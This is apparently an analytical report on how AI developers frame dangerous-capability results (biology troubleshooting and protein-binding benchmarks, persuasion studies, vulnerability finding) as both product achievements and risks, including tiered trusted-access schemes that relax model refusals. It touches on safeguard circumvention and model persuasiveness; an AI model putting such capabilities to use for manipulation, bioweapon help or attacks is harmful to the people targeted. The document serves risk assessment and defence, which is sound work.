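OpenAI built a second protocol test, TroubleshootingBench, to measure knowledge that people acquire by doing laboratory work and seldom write down. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to transcribe protocols they had used. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. The scientists wrote three questions for each of the 52 protocols. Each question includes a realistic mistake in carrying out the procedure, such as a poor technique for breaking up a sample, and a description of the failed result. Other experts reviewed the questions. Because the protocols are not online, a model cannot answer by recalling a published text.

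OpenAI's threshold of 36.4% is the 80th-percentile score among twelve other PhD scientists. GPT-5.5 scored 44.1%, so it is below the expert baseline on glaring errors in well-known protocols but above it on subtler errors in unpublished ones. The table shows these results alongside those from OpenAI's two other tests of laboratory knowledge. It also includes GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained further for biology and released to vetted organisations in June 2026.

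| Test | Expert baseline | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% (consensus of 19) | 37.3% | 36.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12) | 44.1% | 53.3% |
| Unwritten knowledge relevant to biological threats, multiple choice | 80% (consensus) | 78.3% | 81.1% |
| Virology troubleshooting, select all correct answers | 22.1% (median) | 53.7% | 51.2% |

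The kind of baseline partly explains the pattern. GPT-5.5 scores below the baseline wherever OpenAI uses a consensus and above it wherever OpenAI uses a single position in the ranking of experts. A consensus of the twelve experts on TroubleshootingBench might well have scored above 36.4%, and perhaps above 44.1%. The 80th percentile of twelve people is also near the third-best score, so one or two different volunteers could have moved the threshold by several points. The model's result is still important because it did better than most of the PhD scientists on questions whose answers it could not have looked up. That is stronger evidence of practical knowledge than anything in the Claude for Life Sciences announcement.

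In the April card, OpenAI gives the baselines in the text and plots the models' scores in charts. The June card has the exact scores but leaves out the expert baselines, which readers need to recognize a score as a warning. A reader who had only the June card would not learn that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had slightly exceeded the 80% consensus baseline on knowledge relevant to biological threats, while ordinary GPT-5.5 had not. The margin is only about one point, and GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 81.67%, so the result is hardly a new danger.

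### GPT-5.5 as a co-scientist

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 cites GeneBench and BixBench, which both test data analysis, as evidence of scientific ability. It does not mention ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench. GeneBench sets multi-stage analysis problems in genetics and quantitative biology. The data may contain errors or hidden confounders (outside factors that distort a result), and the model has to choose suitable statistical methods with little guidance. OpenAI says the tasks often correspond to several days' work for an expert. GPT-5.5 scored 25.0%, up from 19.0% for GPT-5.4. On BixBench, a test of practical bioinformatics, it scored 80.5%, up from 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model could meaningfully speed up biomedical research as a "bona fide co-scientist".

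The system card's biological-risk section includes neither benchmark. It has the protocol and virology tests, along with narrower tests of biochemistry, protein binding and DNA design. There is a case for this division, because someone trying to produce a known biological agent probably needs help with failed procedures more than with the statistics of a large genetic dataset, while a pharmaceutical company has plenty of use for the statistics. But it also means that customers have no published figure for how GPT-5.5 compares with experts at data analysis, and readers of the risk section cannot see how fast the model's analytical skills are improving.

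OpenAI does track general progress in the card, using a set of biochemistry questions. GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, against 30.97% for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI called a modest improvement. It had decided beforehand to investigate if a new model gained 30 points on its predecessor. That rule could miss gradual change, since three successive models could gain 20 points each, taking the score from 31% to 91%, without triggering an investigation. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic compares the model's answers to unusual biology questions with those of earlier models, but treats the result as weak evidence because small steps can hide the crossing of an important threshold.

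Anthropic's documents present bioinformatics as both a commercial skill and a possible biological risk. In the October 2025 announcement, Anthropic told scientists that Sonnet 4.5 had improved on BixBench. According to the system card, it had also tested the model on six pathogen-related computational biology tasks, and three scores were clearly below its threshold for concern. The card also said that the model was "trending towards" being able to speed up such work. Some of the scores were hard to interpret because the model could find answers in the literature instead of working them out.

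The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored higher than all the human experts on SecureBio's tests of knowledge. In open-ended conversations, according to OpenAI's summary in the card, it also planned experiments at the level of ambitious postdoctoral projects and reconciled conflicting papers. A customer would take this as support for the word "co-scientist", but SecureBio took it as a reason for continued concern about experts who might use the model to plan harm, particularly since it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. OpenAI states in the launch post that it treats GPT-5.5 as High in biology, though it does so in a section about cybersecurity, well after the passage on science.

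### Protein binding as a risk test and as a success

Many medicines work by binding to a protein in the body and blocking or activating it. OpenAI uses protein binding as a risk test because knowledge of how a protein's sequence determines its function could also serve offensive purposes. For each problem, GPT-5.5 received five candidate proteins with very similar sequences, all meant to bind to the same spot on a target. Specialised prediction software had rated all five highly, but laboratory experiments had shown that only one binds. The model also had access to predicted 3D structures, a computer and a browser, but was not told how many of the five bind.

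OpenAI set 50% as the threshold for concern. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% as pass@4, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 3.13%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 had minimal ability of this kind, but its score is far below what guessing would achieve. Someone who picked one candidate at random in each of four attempts would be right at least once about 59% of the time. If the task was to identify the exact set of binders, tossing a coin for each candidate would still succeed at least once in four attempts about 12% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the model usually marked several candidates as binders, since the software had approved them all. If so, the 0.4% score would reflect the scoring rule as well as the model's knowledge of proteins.

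Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) presents protein-binding results as an achievement. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview designed small binding proteins from scratch, mostly against well-studied targets. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two outside firms that made and tested the designs, had used the targets in earlier competitions and benchmarks. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 worked, with at least one success against 14 of the 15 targets. Opus 4.8 had a hit rate of 22.6%. Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 26.7% when it worked on all the targets together and 35.1% when it worked on one at a time. Anthropic puts the typical rate in the field at 10–15%.

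These laboratory results are better evidence of a useful ability than any quiz score. It is harder to tell how much of the credit belongs to Claude, which ran publicly available design software and had up to 12,500 hours of high-end processor time for a single 48-hour session. According to *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), the team wrote the working knowledge of a design campaign into the prompt but didn't tell the model where to bind or what sequence to use. The typical rate of 10–15% comes from a public database of other people's projects, not from a controlled comparison with an expert who had the same prompt and computing budget. On one target, none of Claude's 90 designs had a confirmed effect.

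OpenAI's 0.4% and Anthropic's 35.1% are compatible, even apart from the difference in models, because the tests measured different abilities. Anthropic tested whether a model with good software can produce some proteins that bind. OpenAI tested whether a model can predict which of the designs that the software rates highly will fail. Anthropic's results suggest that this remains difficult, since about two-thirds of the designs Mythos Preview submitted in its best set-up didn't work. Mythos Preview didn't need to predict the failures, because it could submit 30 designs per target and the laboratory would test which ones worked.

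OpenAI set its threshold at 50% because errors compound. A project with five steps that each succeed 35% of the time would succeed only about 0.5% of the time. But that calculation assumes one attempt per step. If 35% of designs work and their results are independent, ten designs will include at least one success about 99% of the time. The real odds vary widely by target, and tests cost money. Still, where a drug company or someone intending harm can make and test many designs, a model that succeeds on well under 50% of attempts could be very useful to them. A risk test would capture this better if it measured what the model achieves together with public tools. SecureBio's ABLE test is closer to this, since the model works through a dual-use protein design task with biological AI tools. After SecureBio corrected for refusals, GPT-5.5 did about as well on it as other leading models.

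Anthropic put the warning in the same post as the achievement. Near the middle, it explains that such abilities could help people develop biological weapons, and that protein design is therefore unavailable to the public in Claude Fable 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reported both sides and noted that the results had not been through outside peer review. Opus 4.8, the less capable of the two models, also beat the typical hit rate, and it alone succeeded against a target that had defeated several expert groups. Restricting only the strongest model would therefore not withhold the ability altogether. On its September 2026 launch page for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic again presented binders as an achievement, this time from Mythos 5.1. On three targets, they bound ten times as strongly as the best entries in Adaptyv Bio's competitions.

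### Life-science launches in 2026

Data analysis has remained the main selling point. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) introduced a new benchmark in April. When Claude solved one of the benchmark's hardest problems, it typically did so in only one or two of five attempts, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), published the same month, reported a leading score on BixBench. According to The Decoder, that score was 75.1%, compared with 73.2% for GPT-5.4. A week later, the general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 80.5%.

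The GPT-Rosalind launch also included tests used in risk assessment. OpenAI reports that the model beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 LABBench2 tasks, with the largest gain in designing the materials for molecular cloning. Cloning was one of the four LAB-Bench abilities Anthropic had used as a risk test for Sonnet 4.5. In another test, the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished RNA sequences, and the model had to predict their function and design better ones. OpenAI compared the results with 57 earlier scores from human experts.

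Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview what appears to be the same task to assess the model against CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons. An independent web page about Anthropic's tests, *Dyno Therapeutics*, describes a challenge from the company of that name with unpublished sequences, 57 human participants, and the same two parts, prediction and design. If the tasks are the same, one company used a high ranking among the 57 experts as a selling point, while Anthropic treated it as evidence about a weapons threshold.

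GPT-Rosalind ranked above the 95th percentile of experts for prediction and around the 84th for design, but these rankings are less impressive than they look because OpenAI counted the best of ten submissions. The best of ten randomly chosen human scores would on average be at about the 91st percentile. The design result is therefore no better than the expected best of ten ordinary participants, and a single submission from the model may rank nearer the middle. The best-of-ten score may still be good enough for a company that can test ten designs, and a risk assessor should use it for the same reason.

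In June 2026, OpenAI departed from the earlier division by advertising laboratory troubleshooting itself. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports a score of 63.2% on LabWorkBench, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. In this test, the model has to connect changes in real laboratory protocols with their results in order to fix or improve a procedure. The system card for the same model puts LabWorkBench in a chapter on "beneficial" abilities and TroubleshootingBench in the next chapter, on risk. OpenAI says the two chapters measure "related but distinct" abilities.

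The scores suggest that at least these two tests are closely related. The extra training raised the model's LabWorkBench score by 7.4 points and its TroubleshootingBench score by 9.2, although OpenAI had trained it for beneficial research and not specifically on virology or the creation of threats. The score on open-ended ProtocolQA fell by about one question in 108, a negligible change. OpenAI writes that the new model matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology, but its own tables also show the new model slightly behind on ProtocolQA and DNA design.

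Putting both chapters in one document lets a reader see that a gain in usefulness came with a gain on a risk test, but it doesn't make every figure easier to compare. In the June documents, GPT-5.5 scores 20.4% on GeneBench and the new, specialised model scores 21.6%. GPT-5.5's April launch post gave its score as 25.0%. The gap between the two GPT-5.5 figures is nearly four times the improvement that OpenAI advertises. A change in settings or in the benchmark could explain the gap, but a customer who compared the new model's score with the April figure would think the new model was worse.

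OpenAI also changed where it applies the safeguards. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, it relies mainly on trusted access, checking each organisation's purpose, governance and security before letting its staff use the model, and on monitoring afterwards. OpenAI does not block answers automatically in real time, and it trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though the model should still refuse clearly malicious ones. R&D World reported that a related programme, Rosalind Biodefense, had started on 29 May, days before the update. On 11 September, OpenAI ended the research preview and opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices to take effect on 5 October.

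## Persuasion scores in safety frameworks, research papers and products

In February 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 a "Medium" risk for persuasion. The scale in the *GPT-4.5 system card* had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Under its own rules, OpenAI could release a model only if the risk was Medium or lower with safeguards in place. Seven weeks later, OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework. Much of the best evidence on AI persuasion since then has come from universities and the UK's AI Security Institute.

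### Ways of measuring persuasion

In its early persuasion tests, OpenAI ranked arguments written by its models against human replies from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion they are willing to reconsider and others try to change it. One result became the headline of an early 2025 article, *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit*. A rank doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved. If most replies on the forum persuade nobody, a model could beat 82% of them and still persuade hardly anyone.

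A cheaper test replaces the human audience with a second AI model. The headline *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is better at convincing other AIs to give it money* came from one such test. Arguments that no person would accept may work on a model, so this is weak evidence that a model can persuade people. OpenAI said at the time that it was revising its methods for testing real-world persuasion risks.

Larger studies measure the change in opinion directly, with ratings of agreement from 0 to 100, and add a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Leaving aside statistical adjustments,

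persuasive effect = average final agreement with persuasion − average final agreement without it

The result is measured in points on the scale, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten went from complete disagreement to complete agreement. Some studies also measure behaviour, for instance by giving participants money and letting them donate it.

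*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) instead measures whether a model tries to persuade at all. A second model rates each message from 0 to 100 for the attempt, whether or not it works. This is suited to testing safeguards, because a very persuasive model that refuses to argue for harmful causes would score low.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy. A model would have been rated Critical if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest.

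Under the version of 15 April 2025, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says it removed persuasion because the risk does not fit these criteria, and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion fails. It may be severity, because the framework counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a manipulated election might not provably cause any of these. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought the only technical explanation was the last criterion, and objected that harm from a highly persuasive model could be hard to undo because the people it had persuaded would not want to undo it. OpenAI also left persuasion out of the framework's research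 categories, which are for risks that are not ready for formal thresholds.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected other objections for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because the models are growing more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about developers lowering the priority of a risk just as their systems approach it.

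Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) gives Bogen's worry some support, reporting that OpenAI's recent models had already risen to Medium on persuasion. But a Medium score did not block a release, and in the same revision OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels for every risk because they had played no part in its operations.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Fortune anonymously, defended the change. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more amorphous risk than weapons or cyberattacks, so it seemed reasonable to handle it through terms of service. Later studies measure persuasion quite precisely, which weakens his first argument, though they take months. His second argument largely stands, because nobody has established how large a shift on an opinion scale would amount to severe harm.

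### Where manipulation is still a tracked risk

Five months after OpenAI's revision, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still lists manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and hacking.

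In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described the threshold as "exploratory", which suggests that the company is less sure where to set it than where to set its other thresholds. Its researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to a comparison group without AI, a model that steers them explicitly, or a model that steers them less openly. Afterwards, they measure attitudes and behaviour. They report a model's efficacy separately from its propensity, meaning how readily it manipulates. The distinction matters because an honest argument and a manipulative one can move opinion by the same number of points, so a risk assessor can't tell from opinion change alone which one the model used.

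Developers can follow the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to always assess four risks: weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. This is firmer than some had feared in April 2025, when members of the European Parliament complained that a draft made testing for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary.

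The same four risks appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company handles systemic risks. OpenAI therefore still covers manipulation, although it dropped persuasion from the framework whose High and Critical thresholds trigger its strongest safeguards.

### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study of the subject so far may be Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. By varying the models and their instructions, the researchers could estimate how much each factor adds:

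| Factor | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Extra training of open models to choose the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| A prompt to give facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

The first row is a reason to doubt the r/ChangeMyView ranks as a measure of danger, because a test of single written arguments leaves out the back-and-forth that makes chatbots more persuasive. In the last row, supplying information worked better than personalization, which goes against a common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting what it knows about them. The information prompt raised the effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points on a 100-point scale. The abstract reports this as a 27% boost, which is correct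 but sounds much larger than a gain of about two points.

The training result is the most worrying for risk assessment. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model ranked highest. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. A safety framework that covers only the strongest models would not cover small models made more persuasive in this way. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

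Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points on persuasion. That is more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A persuasion score in a system card may therefore be a poor guide to how persuasive the same product is after an update.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the AI Security Institute and several universities, used a much harder human baseline than Reddit. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten policy questions, such as whether the UK should keep the monarchy, by text with an AI model or a person, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI model about something neutral.

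The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best persuaders in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect over control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
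| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They then made about 54% more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the average for AI.

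The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take about 1.7 points, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The AI's advantage in these experiments therefore seems to come from how much it can say in the time available rather than from special skill with words.

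The format also affects the human baseline. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of their messages but may have slowed them down. Canvassers who normally talk to people had to type to strangers. The results are strong evidence that AI persuades better than experts in a text chat, but much weaker evidence that it would do so on a doorstep or in a courtroom. The model's speed still counts in full for a risk report, because someone running an influence campaign would have no reason to slow it down.

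The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a chat with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers by 6.4 pence, which is the source of the claim that AI was "nearly 3x" as effective.

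People in the control group also gave, so a threefold effect does not mean that the AI raised three times as much money. If the control group gave 30 pence on average, the totals would be 47.2 pence per person with the AI and 36.4 with the canvassers, or about 30% more with the AI. The multiple is also imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 12.8 pence. The difference of 10.8 pence between the two effects is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4 to 15.1.

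How long such effects last is relevant to OpenAI's decision. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A follow-up to the 2026 study that September, five to ten months after most participants' conversations, found that the effects of both AI and human persuaders had decayed substantially, and no longer detected any effect on donations. This supports the view that the harm from an ordinary conversation can be remedied. It is less reassuring about elections, because a voter who changes his mind a month later can't change his vote. It also doesn't settle thezvi's objection, which concerns models far more persuasive than these.

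### Persuasion as a selling point

The results OpenAI and Anthropic feature in the launch posts described earlier are for coding, hacking, mathematics and science. It is unclear whether a major developer has ever advertised a persuasion score in this way. A developer might prefer not to for several reasons, though all are hypotheses.

One explanation is the lack of a respectable buyer. Hacking scores appeal to security teams and protocol scores to drug companies, but the obvious customer for political persuasion is a campaign, and OpenAI prohibits using its tools for campaigning and lobbying. Political persuasion is only part of the field, though. Charities need donors, health agencies want people to accept good advice, and researchers at Cornell and MIT found that chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories. Any of these buyers could openly acknowledge an interest in persuasion.

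Concern for reputation may matter more than the ban on campaigning. A persuasion score measures what a model can do to people, including the customer reading the post, whereas a hacking score measures what it can do to software. A company that wants users to trust its chatbot's answers has little to gain from advertising that the chatbot can change their politics. If reputation is the main reason, developers can be expected to avoid publishing scores for sales and fundraising too, but to be willing to publish those if the main reason is the ban.

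Another possible explanation is cost and time. A coding benchmark runs automatically, whereas the four experiments of 2026 needed nearly 7,000 participants and took seven months, which is longer than the gap between some model releases. A developer could run a smaller study, but a small lead over a rival would then be hard to tell from chance.

Developers may also be selling persuasive ability under other names. In the system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) highlights a broader knowledge base and conversation that feels more natural. Both are normal things to want in an assistant, but if persuasion depends mainly on how many relevant facts a model can supply, a well-informed assistant will also be persuasive when told to argue a case.

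Smaller firms may have fewer reservations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 case study from the campaign vendor Convos about a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and an NPR report from July on AI in political text messages. Vendors commonly publish case studies to win clients, so there seems to be some market for AI conversation in politics, although a vendor's own account would be poor evidence of how well it works. The AI Security Institute treats the test data as dual-use. Its policy prevents the researchers from sharing most of their transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because others could use them, together with the persuasion results, to train more persuasive models.

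## The view that both readings are true

People who defend software need many of the same skills as people who attack it. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on this overlap to justify treating a hacking score as both an achievement and a danger.

A model finds flaws by reading code and working out how it could misbehave, and that work is the same whether someone then repairs the flaws or exploits them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a programme that gives selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. The maintainers have fixed both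 flaws, but a criminal with the same model could have found them too.

Both companies also expect the ability to spread regardless of what they do. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. In the GPT-5.5 launch post, OpenAI expects such abilities to become "broadly distributed" and concludes that the best course is to use them for defence. If they are right, withholding a model and its scores would not remove the danger and would leave defenders less time to prepare.

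Defenders also have to know about an ability before they can use it or protect themselves against it. A hospital that will never use Mythos Preview can still install updates sooner and require stronger logins once it learns how quickly a model can find flaws. On this view, Mythos Preview's 83% on CyberGym belongs in both a launch post and a risk report, because it gives defenders a reason to want the model and Anthropic a reason to restrict it. Anthropic presents both readings in the Glasswing announcement, using CyberGym to show how far the model is ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and warning that the fallout from such abilities could be severe.

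The claim that attack and defence share one skill holds best for finding flaws. Once a flaw is found, the attacker has to build a working exploit, while the defender has to write, test and distribute a fix. Defenders sometimes need exploits as well, to prove that a flaw is serious or that a patch works. A CyberGym score therefore supports the claim better than an ExploitBench score, which depends on the later steps of an attack.

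Anthropic's prediction that dangerous capabilities would spread has partly come true. Three months after Anthropic made it, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, but that is only one of the many rivals Anthropic expected. Defenders need to know about these capabilities, which is a good reason to publish results, but a developer can do that without using the results as a selling point.

### How trusted access works

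When the same ability serves both attackers and defenders, developers can try to distinguish between their users. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argues that risk depends on the model, who is using it, and how much access they have. The approach also has a practical motive, because many defenders had been running into refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

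OpenAI limits the hacking help its models give ordinary users by filtering requests and training the models to refuse. Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI started in February 2026, loosens these limits for vetted users. In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers under the name Daybreak, its brand for security products. For the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, an individual must be an adult with a paid plan, prove their identity and protect the account with a physical security key. Organisations describe their security work and how they will use the model. OpenAI reviews each application, so paying does not guarantee access. Only organisations can apply for the higher tier, Daybreak Red.

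At first, Anthropic chose the users itself. Project Glasswing started with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. On 6 October, it expanded its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which takes applications, to three tiers and said that Glasswing members would move to the highest.

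| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Specialised hacking models and fewer refusals on Astra, for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system) and exploit development |
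| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

OpenAI's two access tiers, Blue and Red, are very different in practice. OpenAI reports that Blue access raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate for advanced hacking requests only from 1.5% to 2.0%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters, but the general model still refuses nearly all of the riskiest requests because of its training.

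Anthropic asks for more evidence as the risk rises. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show a professional accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw, and must attest that it runs background checks. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant in collaboration with the US government.

Some uses are prohibited even for vetted users. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems among the things OpenAI's safeguards still block. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and election interference in every tier. Refusals alone can't easily enforce these rules, because the same attack is a legitimate test if the system's owner has agreed to it and a crime otherwise. A model can't verify that consent from the request, so both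 companies also monitor how approved customers use the models.

A developer can also give customers a model's results without access to the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, runs Mythos 5 in the background and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer can't prompt Mythos 5 to write an exploit. This arrangement separates defence from attack more than the others do, though a list of flaws would still help an attacker who managed to scan someone else's code.

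### What the programmes have found and fixed

Most of the published results are the companies' own counts. VulnCheck (2026), a security company, produced an outside count by examining Anthropic's public ledger of reported flaws about five months after Glasswing began. In the table, "serious" means rated high or critical in severity.

| What the count covers | Who counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found by Glasswing partners, to 22 May | Partners and Anthropic | More than 10,000 serious flaws |
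| Sample of the findings Mythos Preview rated serious in open-source software, to 22 May | Six outside firms, with a few checked by Anthropic | 1,587 of 1,752 were real, and 1,094 were serious |
| Flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects, to 2 November | Anthropic | 5,087 reported, 629 known to be fixed |
| Entries in Anthropic's ledger, about September | VulnCheck | 2,736 listed, 202 fixed |
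| Findings from OpenAI's Codex Security, March to June | OpenAI | More than 500,000 automatically judged fixed, and more than 70,000 marked as fixed by human reviewers |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet, to October | OpenAI | 858 issues found, 263 patches produced, 143 accepted by maintainers |

The outside firms' check is the best evidence that the model finds real flaws. The firms work with Anthropic, so they are not fully independent, but they reproduced the findings themselves. About 91% of the findings were real, but only 62% were serious, so the model had overrated more than a third of its findings. Anthropic's May update on Project Glasswing (2026) has no comparable breakdown for the partners' 10,000 findings. It does report that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus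 4.6.

The largest number in the table, the half-million findings that OpenAI reported in June, is the hardest to interpret. Most of these findings are probably minor, since in April OpenAI credited Codex Security with contributing to more than 3,000 fixes of serious flaws. The figures for Patch the Planet, in which security experts help open-source projects, are smaller but more informative because the projects' maintainers decided which patches to accept, although OpenAI compiled the figures.

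VulnCheck calculated that only 0.8% of Anthropic's 26,153 findings had been fixed. This figure makes the programme look worse than it is, because the total includes findings that Anthropic had not yet confirmed or reported to anyone. Of the flaws in the ledger, 7.4% were fixed. VulnCheck also relied on Anthropic's records, so it could check whether they were consistent but not whether they were complete. In June, VulnCheck had found only 27 fixed flaws in the ledger, although Anthropic claimed 88 published security advisories.

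The security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but was suspicious of how few patches had followed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and expected readers to trust it. Anthropic says publishing details before users have installed a fix would put them at risk. That is a good reason to withhold details of particular flaws, but it means outsiders have to take much of the defensive benefit on trust for months.

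### Whether defenders can keep up

Anthropic's own figures suggest that reports are arriving faster than maintainers can deal with them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a statement that, as of 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes. By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) showed 5,087 reports and 629 fixes. The share fixed had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of flaws without a known fix had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports (61%) would still have had no known fix more than five months later.

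In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days it normally allows before publishing details, some projects fix flaws without announcing the fix, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason can't explain the 967, whose 90 days ended by late August. The third is probably the most important, since some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

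A delay matters more when attackers have good models too. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch, and users then have to install the update. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's attack on a browser took 29 hours. These times suggest that a capable attacker could finish well before an ordinary patch reaches users, although they are not directly comparable, because an attacker may spend those hours on a flaw that someone has already fixed.

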